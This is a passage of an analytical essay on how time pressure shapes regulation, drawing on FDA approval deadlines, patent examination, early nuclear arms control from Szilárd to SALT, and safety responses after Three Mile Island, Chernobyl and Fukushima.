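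The calculation counts each extra reported death as one that a careful review would have prevented. But a report shows only that somebody suspected the drug, and the patient may have died of the disease it was meant to treat. Many deaths caused by drugs also go unreported, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Cohen and colleagues assume that regulators would still have approved the same drugs after a careful review, but with better labels and doses. They present the result as a rough estimate of the harm, which they couldn't compare with the benefits to patients.

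Those benefits could be larger. If regulators are normally too cautious, a lax review may bring them closer to the best standard even though it lets through more side effects. Suppose a drug would save 2,000 lives a year, and two more months of review would produce a better label. The delay would lead to about 330 deaths. If the hurried label causes 50 deaths a year and doctors take five years to discover the fault, it leads to 250 deaths, so the faster review is better. If the drug would save only 1,000 lives a year, the delay leads to about 170 deaths, and the careful review is better.

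Excessive caution wouldn't justify the December surge, though, since there is no reason to loosen the standard only at the end of the year. Cohen and colleagues suggest limiting the approvals in any month to twice the average of the previous eleven. They also propose a "holding tank", in which drugs approved during a rush get a second look in January before they go on sale. A legislature could similarly delay the start date of a hurried safety law and require a review in the meantime.

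### Less time for each patent

Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman (2017) followed individual examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office through promotions, which let them compare the same person's work under different time limits. Examiners get less time for each application when they move up a grade, because the office expects senior staff to work faster. After promotion, they scrutinised applications less and granted more patents. Frakes and Wasserman also found evidence that the additional patents were of below-average quality.

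Following the same examiners before and after promotion removes one weakness of the drug studies, since a careless examiner is careless at both times. However, senior examiners also have more experience, and supervisors may check their work less closely, so some of the change could have causes other than the time allowed.

In both agencies, haste made officials more likely to approve applications. A patent examiner has to find earlier inventions to justify a refusal, which takes time. Drug regulators have other reasons to lean towards approval. Nobody sees the harm that a rejected drug would have caused. Cohen and colleagues also point out that the public and the press judge an agency by how many drugs it approves, and that companies and patients object immediately to a rejection.

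Haste can make a safety law too broad or too weak, depending on which choice is easiest to make and defend at the time. We can't infer which from the bias in drug approvals, because approving a drug permits a risk, whereas passing a safety law usually restricts one. A government that has promised to act before an election gets credit for passing something, so haste may push it towards a law that is broader than necessary. If companies have supplied the only finished draft, haste may instead produce a weak law.

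### The case for statutory deadlines

The US Congress sets deadlines for many agencies, including those responsible for pesticides and road safety. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008), by Jacob Gersen and Anne Joseph O'Connell, is one of the few works to offer hypotheses about both the benefits and the risks of this practice, according to Carpenter and colleagues.

The main argument for deadlines is that an agency can block a policy by not deciding. A company can challenge a rejection, but it can do little about an application the agency doesn't review. Elected politicians have trouble preventing this by other means. Cutting a slow agency's budget may leave it with fewer staff and make it slower still, and extra money may not go to the work that is late. A deadline targets the delay directly, and anyone can see whether the agency has met it. The political scientist Cornelius Kerwin,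 whom Carpenter and colleagues quote, considers deadlines the most powerful indirect way for Congress to hold agencies to account.

If a law tells an agency to regulate a dangerous chemical but sets no date, companies that benefit from delay can keep asking for one more study. A deadline protects the public from such delays. It can also help companies plan their investments, because they know when a decision will come.

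A deadline does not give an agency more capacity. In 1988 Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency ten years to re-review 700 pesticide substances. Later laws set further deadlines for this work and gave the agency fees to pay for it. An agency that can't finish all its work in time has to neglect some of it, and it may choose the parts outsiders are least likely to notice, such as consultation or the wording of a label.

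Deadlines can also hurt the people who asked for them. Patient groups campaigned for faster drug approval, but Carpenter and colleagues quote an AIDS activist who later said, "We have arrived in hell", because toxic drugs had reached the market without good evidence that they worked. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm. Patients got earlier access to every useful drug that the FDA approved faster, and studies of late safety problems don't measure that benefit.

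How a deadline penalizes lateness may matter as much as its length. Under the 1992 Act, the FDA got full credit for a decision on the last permitted day and none for a decision one day later. A penalty that grew gradually would give officials less reason to cut corners in the final week. Cohen and colleagues note that earlier researchers have proposed grace periods as another remedy. In spring 2008 the FDA began to follow the review targets less strictly.

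### From routine decisions to first rules

Drug regulators and patent examiners judge a known kind of product. The FDA receives 100 to 150 applications for new drugs a year and approves about 60% of them. Its reviewers know what a good trial looks like, and they can compare a new heart drug with older ones. By the time an application arrives, the company has usually spent five to ten years testing the drug on people, so the deadline shortens only the last part of a long investigation.

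Officials who write the first rules for a new technology have no such routine. They may have to decide what counts as the technology, which harms to measure and who should measure them before they can judge any product. A ten-month limit could do more damage to this work than to a drug review, which follows an established procedure that already contains most of the necessary checks.

Regulators can also find and correct mistakes more easily with drugs than with new technologies. They collect reports of side effects, and they can change a label or remove one drug without rewriting the law. They can usually wait for better evidence while doctors use older treatments, except in emergencies such as a pandemic, when patients may need a vaccine quickly. A first rule for a new technology may have no reporting system, and the people who wrote it may never learn that it covers the wrong thing. The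 drug studies can help predict which steps people will skip in a hurry, but because of these differences, their odds ratios don't apply to a new law or treaty.

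## Nuclear weapons control from 1934 to 1972

The people who first tried to control nuclear weapons had no established procedure to follow, and they were often badly wrong about how much time they had. Between 1934 and 1972, scientists and governments tried secrecy, a world authority for atomic energy, a ban on tests and limits on missiles. Some began years before the danger arrived, while others hurried at the last moment, so their efforts help separate the effects of haste from those of starting late.

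### Szilárd and the fear of a German bomb

In 1934 Leó Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for London, filed a secret British patent on the nuclear chain reaction. In such a reaction, a neutron (a particle found in the core of atoms) strikes an atom, which releases more neutrons that strike more atoms. If each step releases more than one neutron on average, the reaction can grow very fast. The first atomic bomb was 11 years away, and nobody had yet found a material that would react this way.

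Katja Grace wrote a 2015 case study of Szilárd for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from AI, and MIRI summarised it in *New report*. Grace found it unclear whether Szilárd wanted the patent to keep the idea secret or to bring it to the attention of the armed forces, but it did neither. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, she asked Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, about the patent. He thinks Szilárd never expected it to stop the Germans. Szilárd wanted British officials to examine the idea and pay for research, but they only agreed to keep it secret.

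Wellerstein doesn't blame them. Physicists discovered fission, the splitting of heavy atoms such as uranium, only at the end of 1938. In 1934 Szilárd was imagining a different reaction, and he planned to begin his search with iridium, 15 elements away from uranium. He was under no time pressure, but he knew too little to direct the work well, a problem Ord calls nearsightedness. His early start still helped, because after five years of thinking about chain reactions, he saw immediately that fission might produce one.

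If the British had paid for his search and it had succeeded, the result might have been worse. According to Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, Szilárd was later glad that he hadn't begun the search in Britain, because Germany might then have built the bomb first. An earlier discovery would have given every country with good physicists more time to develop a weapon before and during the war.

By 1939 Szilárd feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb during the coming war. He cabled other physicists to ask them not to publish anything about chain reactions, and meanwhile ran a small experiment that confirmed that fission releases extra neutrons. Scientists in the United States, Britain and Denmark agreed to his request, but the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused. He published an estimate that each fission released 3.5 neutrons on average (the accepted figure is now about 2.5) and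 commented that a chain reaction seemed possible. According to MIRI, his paper caused several major powers to start nuclear weapons programmes.

Voluntary secrecy is fragile because one refusal can defeat it. If ten laboratories could each make the discovery and each has a 90% chance of agreeing to keep quiet, the chance that all ten agree is only about 35%. With more time, Szilárd might have persuaded Joliot-Curie, or the physicists might have set up a system for reviewing papers before anybody had an important result to publish. But many good scientists weren't yet worried. In 1939, even Enrico Fermi, who later built the first reactor with Szilárd, thought a fission bomb was too speculative to worry about much.

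Szilárd's secrecy campaign made physicists think about security and led to their first serious system for reviewing papers before publication. Grace concludes that, averaged over the ways events could have gone, Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project. They may not have mattered much, because the Germans ended up far behind for unrelated reasons. MIRI notes that nobody had independently checked the study's conclusions, but Wellerstein also considers the campaign Szilárd's most important contribution.

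Szilárd's most famous act was to persuade Albert Einstein to warn President Franklin Roosevelt about the bomb in a letter dated 2 August 1939. Grace and Wellerstein both dispute the popular view, repeated in Physics World, that this letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. Roosevelt responded by setting up a committee that paid for a few experiments, and by 1941 American scientists thought a bomb was probably too difficult to justify the effort. British scientists then concluded that the United States might be able to build one fairly easily. The chair of the American committee didn't pass on their report, so a British visitor had to persuade other officials, especially Vannevar Bush, who ran much of America's wartime research. Bush took control of the work and sped it up, and the bomb-building programme began in late 1942.

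If Wellerstein is right, Szilárd's letter did little to bring the bomb closer. The wider Allied fear of a German bomb probably did much more. It is hard to imagine a government spending $2 billion on an unproven weapon in three years without the war. Bush had forecast a cost of $400 million, a fifth of the actual figure, but he was roughly right that production would start around the end of 1944. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, report that the German programme never got far. They add that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki led the Soviet Union to speed up its own programme and Britain to resume its own. Szilárd had worried about an arms race as well as a German bomb, and the rush to build a bomb before Germany helped to cause that arms race.

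The Allies may still have been right to hurry. In 1942 they couldn't be sure how far the Germans had got, and a German bomb would have been a catastrophe. But the reason for hurrying went away when Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first American test, and the project continued. The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* describes how Szilárd tried to influence what the government did with the bomb. In March 1945 he drafted another letter for Einstein to send to Roosevelt, this time about controlling the bomb after the war, but Roosevelt died before seeing it. In May he met James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, who saw the bomb as a way to intimidate Joseph Stalin. In June he helped to draft a report urging the government to demonstrate the bomb. By then he had very little say in how the government would use it.

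Secrecy also lasted much longer than intended. Wellerstein says the physicists who began it thought it would be temporary, and even military planners expected most of it to end soon after the war. A measure that is easy to reverse in principle may therefore become permanent if nobody has a duty to end it. Secrecy also did harm within the government. In January 1946, one group of American war planners assumed they had 196 atomic bombs, when the country had about seven.

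### International control in 1946

Because so few people knew about the bomb before August 1945, serious work on controlling it began late. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr tried to start earlier, urging Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, in 1944 to open talks with the Soviet Union before the bomb was ready. Churchill suggested that Bohr was close to committing a crime. Henry Stimson, the American Secretary of War, described the problem clearly in April 1945, but officials were busy ending the war and planning the peace. Zaidi and Dafoe find that little serious thought followed until after Hiroshima.

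In January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. Consultants led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer wrote most of the committee's report, which was ready by March. The Acheson–Lilienthal report argued that inspections alone would never be enough, because a country could use the same mines and factories for power stations or for bombs. It proposed that a United Nations authority own all the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous activity itself. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no country would gain a big advantage if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages.

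Two or three months was very little time for such a radical proposal, and the report had at least one serious technical weakness. The consultants hoped to "denature" nuclear fuel by mixing in another form of the same element, so that the fuel would work in a reactor but not in a bomb. They admitted that this wasn't foolproof, and it later proved unworkable. Other scientists criticised the idea soon after the report became public, so a few weeks of outside review might have exposed the weakness before the government relied on it. The report also didn't cover what would happen to existing bombs, but Zaidi and Dafoe think this was probably deliberate, because some supporters wanted to destroy the bombs and others wanted to give them to the United Nations.

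President Harry Truman then chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American plan, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch had three months to revise the report, and he made it much harder for the Soviet Union to accept:

- No country could use its Security Council veto to block punishment for breaking the agreement.
- Punishment would be swift and certain, and could include atomic attack.
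- The first step would be a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources.
- Private companies would keep much of the mining and refining that the report had given to the world authority.

The order of the steps mattered because, once the survey was finished, the United States would know where the Soviet Union's uranium was and would still have its own bombs. It could then abandon the agreement with little to lose. Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that the United States was asking to see both at once.

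Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that Baruch made these changes to protect the United States if the plan failed, keep a role for private business and avoid looking like a mere messenger for somebody else's report. He also chose advisers from among friends and associates who knew little about atomic energy. There is little sign that he made the changes because he was short of time, and another three months might have made no difference.

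Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946 and told the United Nations commission on atomic energy that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which all countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish its own violators, and the Security Council veto would remain. Since only the United States had any bombs, it alone would have to disarm at the start.

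In November the commission accepted an American proposal to report to the Security Council by the end of the year. In December ten countries voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Officials understood the two abstentions as amounting to a veto.

#### Whether haste or distrust sank the plan

The late start, the hope placed in denaturing and the end-of-year deadline support the view that haste was to blame. Baruch also wasted much of the negotiation on the veto. Acheson and others pointed out that the veto hardly mattered, because if a country broke the agreement, the others could respond without the Security Council's permission. Baruch had little room to compromise because he had told the American public that the veto issue was vital. A better prepared negotiator might have avoided this mistake.

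The evidence for distrust is stronger. Historians think Stalin was unlikely to accept any form of international control once he had fully committed to a Soviet bomb after August 1945. He also opposed admitting foreign inspectors. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 the American government had lost whatever hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda purposes.

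Even well-meaning governments would have struggled to agree on inspections. To be sure that the Soviet Union wasn't secretly building bombs, the United States needed inspectors who could go almost anywhere, but those inspectors would also have learned which places to attack. Any inspection system that reassured the Americans would probably have alarmed the Soviets. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes, each of which might have been enough, and they doubt that clearer and better-informed policymaking would have saved the plan.

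The later talks support this view. According to the online essay *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, negotiations continued until the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, and the commission closed in 1952. If a shortage of time had been the main obstacle, the extra years should have brought some progress. Relations between the two countries were worsening, so this isn't a perfect test, but it makes it hard to blame the failure on a lack of time in the first few months.

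Starting earlier would have slightly improved the chance of an agreement. During February and March 1946, while Oppenheimer's group was writing its report, the press revealed a Soviet spy ring in Canada, Soviet troops stayed in Iran past an agreed deadline, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. The talks Bohr wanted in 1944 would have come before these events and before Stalin fully committed to building a bomb. But Zaidi and Dafoe think that only very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or equal military strength on both sides, could have produced an agreement. They also warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

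#### The American monopoly

Despite Baruch's dramatic language, most American officials thought they had plenty of time. Bush and the chemist James Conant had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. But General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and high-grade uranium to build a bomb soon, and one war plan assumed the American monopoly would probably last until 1956. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, about three years after Baruch's speech. Officials who expected a long monopoly had less reason to give it up, so a false sense of safety was one obstacle to agreement.

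But a more accurate sense of urgency might not have made the world safer. Several American generals and writers argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. According to someone in his audience, even the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that only an American nuclear attack could prevent a far worse war later, and that it would soon be too late. George Eliot, a military analyst, wanted the United States to threaten to bomb Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan.

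Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why the United States never launched a preventive attack on the Soviet Union. The public was tired of war, the army had shrunk, and the country had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and little idea where to drop them. They also think that overconfidence about the American lead may have restrained the hawks. If officials had known how fast the Soviet project was advancing, more of them might have supported an attack. The belief that time is running out can therefore make both drastic and careful measures look reasonable, and better forecasts don't determine which kind people will choose.

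The danger grew after the plan failed. There were fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947, more than 100 in 1949, and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons in 1959, many of them hydrogen bombs. But Los Alamos National Laboratory, where Oppenheimer's team had designed the first bombs, credits the plan with a lasting influence on nuclear safeguards, the checks governments use to detect whether anyone is diverting nuclear material to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency, a much weaker body than the one Baruch proposed, was founded in 1957.

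### The Limited Test Ban Treaty

By the mid-1950s many people had a more immediate fear of fallout, the radioactive dust that falls to earth after nuclear tests. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. One American test in 1954 was nearly twice as powerful as its designers expected, and its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A tentative American study in 2001 estimated that fallout from the tests of the 1950s might have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

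In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in Geneva and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect most nuclear tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing while they negotiated a permanent ban, with talks to begin on 31 October. Because they announced the halt in advance, their weapons laboratories hurried to test what they could before it began, and all three countries carried out tests in September and October.

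The talks then stalled for years over how to tell an underground test from an earthquake. A preliminary American analysis in late 1958 suggested that this was much harder than the Geneva scientists had thought, so inspectors would need to visit many more sites. In January 1959 the president's science advisers announced the finding, and American diplomats presented it to the Soviet delegation, which suspected a trick. The analysis had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. The government had classified the work so highly that too few people could check it, and several years passed before anybody found the mistake.

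The negotiators came close to an agreement in the spring of 1960, but the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane on 1 May, shortly before a summit at which the leaders might have settled the remaining points. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. Together they tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

The United States and the Soviet Union could have agreed to a limited test ban instead of holding out for a complete one. In January 1959 John McCone, the head of the American Atomic Energy Commission, suggested banning tests in the atmosphere and leaving underground tests until later. The Secretary of State rejected the idea because the Soviet Union could then end the talks and blame the United States. President Dwight Eisenhower made a similar offer that April, but Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev refused because he wanted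 a complete ban. Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* lists another refusal in February 1960, and Burr and Montford report further American offers in 1961 and 1962. Holding out probably did a lot of harm, because a limited treaty in 1959 might have prevented many of the later atmospheric tests, although a government that wanted to resume testing might have broken it.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, made both leaders more interested in a test ban, but it didn't settle the dispute over inspections. The United States had once wanted about 20 inspections a year but now said eight to ten would be enough, and President John F. Kennedy was privately willing to consider five or six. Khrushchev offered two or three. The disagreement went beyond the number, because he disliked the whole idea of foreign inspectors. He later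 wrote that they would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

Khrushchev continued to reject a limited ban until the late spring of 1963. Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech in June, and on 2 July Khrushchev proposed a limited ban himself because it would avoid the problem of inspections, as the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* recounts. Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* quotes a telegram about the first day from the American negotiator, Averell Harriman. Khrushchev refused any inspections, and Harriman and his British colleague agreed to accept a ban in the atmosphere, in space and under water as a first step towards a complete one.

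The negotiators finished the text on 25 July, and the three governments signed it on 5 August. Although the final round took no more than ten days, the work as a whole wasn't hurried. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* attributes the speed to years of earlier discussion, which had clarified the negotiators' positions and removed many disagreements. ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016), a collection of diplomats' recollections, gives a similar explanation.

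The treaty left out underground tests because five years of argument about inspections had failed, not because the talks were fast. This compromise had been proposed four years earlier, and Harriman accepted it on the first day. The bargaining experiments suggest that hurried negotiators miss deals that would serve both sides better, but the two sides had already spent years looking for one before they met in Moscow. Waiting longer for a full ban would also have been risky. Kennedy died that November, and Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power in October 1964, so new leaders would have had to rebuild the same goodwill.

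Kennedy also hoped that a ban would slow the spread of nuclear weapons. In March 1963 he said that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and he was especially worried about China. His advisers weren't sure that a limited ban would help, because a new nuclear power could still test underground, but they thought it was worth trying. They had less time than Kennedy's remark suggests, because China, which refused to sign, tested its first bomb in October 1964, about 14 months after the treaty.

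Under the treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in the atmosphere, which Burr and Montford call a significant success for public health. France conducted about 50 more atmospheric tests, and China conducted 22 more after its first. The treaty did much less to limit the arms race. Underground testing increased, as EBSCO's *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty* notes, and became routine for the superpowers. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty did little to limit their competition but helped to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, because underground tests cost much more.

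The partial treaty may have made a complete one less likely. Fallout was the danger that most worried the public, so stopping it probably weakened the pressure to stop underground tests too. Governments didn't sign a complete ban until 1996, and the United States and China still hadn't ratified it when Burr and Montford wrote in 2003. But negotiators had failed to agree on a complete ban even when public fear of fallout was at its height, so another year or two of atmospheric testing seems unlikely to have produced one.

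### Multiple-warhead missiles

In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to their first limits on long-range nuclear weapons at the end of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The two countries did not ban multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which allow one missile to carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. The United States was already deploying them.

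Leaving MIRVs out made limits on the number of missiles much less useful. A country with 1,000 missiles can aim at 1,000 targets if each missile has one warhead, and at 3,000 if each has three. MIRVs can also make attacking first more tempting. Suppose both sides have 1,000 missiles with one warhead each. An attacker has to use at least one missile for every missile it destroys, so it gains no advantage in numbers. If each missile has three warheads and every warhead hits, the attacker could destroy all 1,000 enemy missiles with 334 of its own.

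A ban would have been easier before the tests were complete. Each side could watch the other's missile tests from a distance, and a country is unlikely to rely on a complicated weapon that it has never tested. Once the missiles were deployed, satellites could count the silos but not the warheads inside each missile, so checking a ban would have required foreign inspectors, which the Soviet Union had refused in 1963. By then the American armed forces had also paid for the new missiles and built plans around them, which Collingridge would have called entrenchment.

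An earlier attempt to ban MIRVs might still have failed. The United States was ahead, so it had less reason to give up the technology, and the Soviet Union would have had to accept a ban that left its rival knowing more about how to build them. The problem was similar in 1946, when each side wanted the other to give up its advantage first. Still, delay removed the simplest way of checking a ban, and more careful drafting in 1972 couldn't restore it.

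The 1972 agreements were useful in other ways. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, says the SALT treaties didn't fully succeed in cutting existing arsenals but prepared the way for later treaties that went further. The negotiators of those later treaties had to deal with thousands of extra warheads that an early ban on MIRVs might have prevented.

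## Safety rules and emergency measures after nuclear accidents

The arms negotiators were trying to prevent a war that hadn't happened, whereas after a reactor accident few people doubt that the danger is real. The public wants action, but engineers may need months to work out what went wrong. Some of the measures that governments and companies took after the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima have lasted for decades, while others may have caused more deaths than they prevented.

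### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania lost cooling water, and part of its fuel melted. Little radiation escaped. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, stopped issuing operating licences for new plants. The NRC made this decision quickly but could easily reverse it, and the pause gave its staff time to decide what to change and work on permanent rules.

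Those rules took longer. The staff first wrote a general action plan, and the agency did not send plant owners its approved requirements until November 1980, 20 months after the accident. NRC's *Clarification of TMI Action Plan Requirements* (1980), known as NUREG-0737, was a long list covering matters such as operator training, control rooms and emergency planning. The NRC's covering letter gave the owners of operating plants only 45 days to decide whether they could meet the list's dates and to confirm that they would.

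The changes took years. Ten years after the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC reported that it had made substantial changes but still had some work to finish. An NRC history describes the accident as a turning point that led the agency to pay more attention to severe accidents and to human factors, meaning how people understand and operate equipment. Human factors deserved the attention, because the plant's operators had misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling.

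The plant owners moved faster than the regulator. By the end of 1979 they had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced staff to inspect plants and rates each one. In an NRC transcript, an INPO leader recalls that many people in the industry saw the need for such a body within about two months of the accident. He told the commissioners that the industry "had equated safety with compliance with regulation".

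INPO could start quickly without much risk because it didn't have to settle in advance what a safe plant looks like. If its inspectors looked for the wrong things in the first year, they could correct that in the second. Owners also have reasons to take its ratings seriously, because a poor rating can lead to pressure on a company's executives and affects its insurance, according to slides published by CSIS, a research institute in Washington.

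The slides also compare a typical plant in the 1980s with one about 30 years after INPO began. The plant's output rose from 63% to 91% of the maximum, automatic shutdowns fell from seven a year to none, and radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level. Shutdowns are a better measure of gradual improvement than major accidents, which are too rare. But the figures don't show how much of the improvement was due to INPO, because the NRC's new requirements took effect in the same period, operators gained experience, and owners could earn more by keeping their plants running.

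INPO has lasted, and every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it, Camacho reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, credits it for the industry's high level of safety. But several start-ups that plan to build reactors are reluctant to join. A voluntary body works best when every company fears that one accident would ruin them all, and new companies may not share that fear.

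### Correcting the new rules

NUREG-0737 was harder to correct than an inspection programme because it required owners to change particular equipment and procedures. New requirements for existing plants, which the NRC calls backfits, can be expensive because the owner may have to shut the plant down to do the work and may later have to replace the new equipment to meet another requirement. It is difficult to say how much the rules after Three Mile Island added to the cost of nuclear power. American companies were already cancelling reactors before the accident because interest rates were high and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected.

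In 1985 the NRC revised its backfit rule to require staff to justify backfits. The current version in eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, requires a "systematic and documented analysis". The agency can normally impose a backfit only if it would substantially increase protection and the benefit justifies the cost. Exceptions include changes that a plant needs to be adequately safe.

The new procedure didn't work smoothly at first. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1985) reported that NRC staff had followed new procedures for some requirements but imposed others outside them, and that people disagreed about what counted as a backfit. In 1987 a federal appeals court threw out the rule. According to the NRC, the court found it ambiguous about whether the agency would consider costs when deciding what adequate protection required. The agency issued a clearer rule in 1988, nine years after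 the accident.

Requiring a regulator to justify each change makes useless requirements less likely, but it also slows down useful ones. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, investigated the NRC for two years in the mid-1990s and concluded in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* that the agency had given in to the industry for nearly twenty years and let significant safety problems go unfixed. This is consistent with the complaint about unnecessary backfits, since an agency can demand changes that achieve little while it neglects more serious faults. A better rule on backfits would only help with the unnecessary changes.

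### The conventions after Chernobyl

The Soviet government said nothing in public about the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 until two days later, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Exactly five months after the explosion, the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted a treaty that requires governments to warn each other about such accidents. They did so at a three-day special session, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). The same day, they adopted a second convention on helping each other in a nuclear emergency. The notification treaty took effect on 27 October and now has 136 parties, including several international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

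The treaty was easy to agree on partly because it requires so little. According to the IAEA, the treaty applies when radioactive material may cross a border and could affect safety in another country. The government responsible has to report when and where the accident happened, what kind it was, and other information that helps to assess it. It doesn't have to redesign or close a reactor, or admit foreign inspectors. The demand for foreign inspections had blocked a complete nuclear test ban. The assistance convention also requires little, because a government asked for help can decide what it is able to offer.

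Governments also had a common interest in warning each other, because any of them could be downwind of the next accident and none could tell whether it would be giving the warning or needing it. In arms control, by contrast, each side had feared that the other would gain an advantage.

The IAEA had also published voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985, and the experts who met in the summer of 1986 could turn much of this material into binding obligations. As with the Limited Test Ban Treaty, a short final negotiation followed years of other work, so the speed of the last stage doesn't mean that the treaty was hurried. Chernobyl made governments willing to act, but without the guidelines they would probably have needed longer or agreed on something vaguer.

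Governments took far longer to agree on how to run reactors safely than on emergency measures. They adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, eight years after the Chernobyl accident, and even that treaty relies mainly on countries reviewing each other's reports.

Few accidents have tested the notification treaty, so it is hard to judge how well governments have complied with it. Japan reported the Fukushima accident to the IAEA. In autumn 2017, however, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, and no government reported an accident. Scientists traced the release to the southern Urals, but Russia denied responsibility. The amounts that reached other countries were too small to endanger health, so a government could argue that the treaty didn't require a report. The treaty's narrow wording made agreement easy, but it also lets the country where an accident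 happens judge whether it has to report it.

### Moving people away

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi power station, and three reactors melted down. Japanese authorities evacuated the surrounding area, as Soviet authorities had done around Chernobyl.

In *J-value assessment of relocation measures following the nuclear power plant accidents*, Waddington, Thomas and colleagues (2017) asked whether long-term relocation made sense. The J-value is the cost of a safety measure divided by the most it would be reasonable to spend on the life expectancy it adds. A value above 1 means the measure costs too much for what it achieves. For Chernobyl, the method supported moving people who would otherwise have lost at least nine months of life expectancy, according to the University of Bristol.

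| Relocation | People moved | Share for whom the J-value supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | about 115,000 | 26% to 62% |
| Chernobyl, from 1990 | 220,000 | none |
| Fukushima, from 2011 | 160,000 | none |

For Chernobyl as a whole, the method therefore supports relocation for only 9% to 22% of the 335,000 people who moved.

The results depend on which harms are counted. The method compares money with life expectancy, so it leaves out the fear of living on contaminated land and the loss of a farm whose produce nobody will buy. An average can also hide a few badly contaminated villages. But a fuller account would also include the damage to people's health when relocation costs them their work, neighbours and doctors, which could make relocation look worse. The analysis has critics, and the same journal later published a *Reply to Kasperski, Kuchinskaya and Josephson* (2018).

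A more basic limit is that Waddington and colleagues assess long-term relocation rather than evacuation in the first few days. Officials at Fukushima didn't know at first how much more radiation would escape. Suppose they had thought there was a 10% chance of a much larger release that would kill 2,000 people if everyone stayed. Staying would then cause 200 deaths on average. If a rushed evacuation would kill 50 frail people, the officials should order it, even though there is a 90% chance that those 50 people will die for nothing. If measurements a month later lowered their estimate of the chance of a large release to 0.1%, going home would cause two deaths on average, and keeping everyone away could easily cause more.

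The order to leave may therefore have been right, even if people were away for too long. The University of Bristol reports that about 85,000 of the 111,000 people the Japanese government had moved hadn't returned after four and a half years. By then officials had years of radiation measurements, so the emergency can't explain why so many people were still away.

Haste did cause some deaths at Fukushima. Dozens of patients died during or soon after the evacuation of hospitals and nursing homes near the plant, some after long journeys without proper care. The authorities could have reduced this harm by preparing years earlier, since an emergency leaves no time to do so. They could have arranged suitable vehicles and receiving hospitals, or planned to shelter the frailest patients where they were until safe transport arrived.

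The Chernobyl relocation that is hardest to defend was also the slowest. According to the South West Nuclear Hub's *J-Value Rating Service For Assessing Nuclear Safety Systems*, people who moved four years after the accident were spared the loss of at most three months of life. Waddington and colleagues note that a 1992 study for the IAEA and the European Commission found that radiation risks couldn't justify this move. The Soviet authorities had more time and better data than in 1986, yet made a worse decision. One likely reason is that the public had stopped believing official assurances, and more time doesn't help much when people distrust those who present the evidence.

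### Closing reactors in Japan

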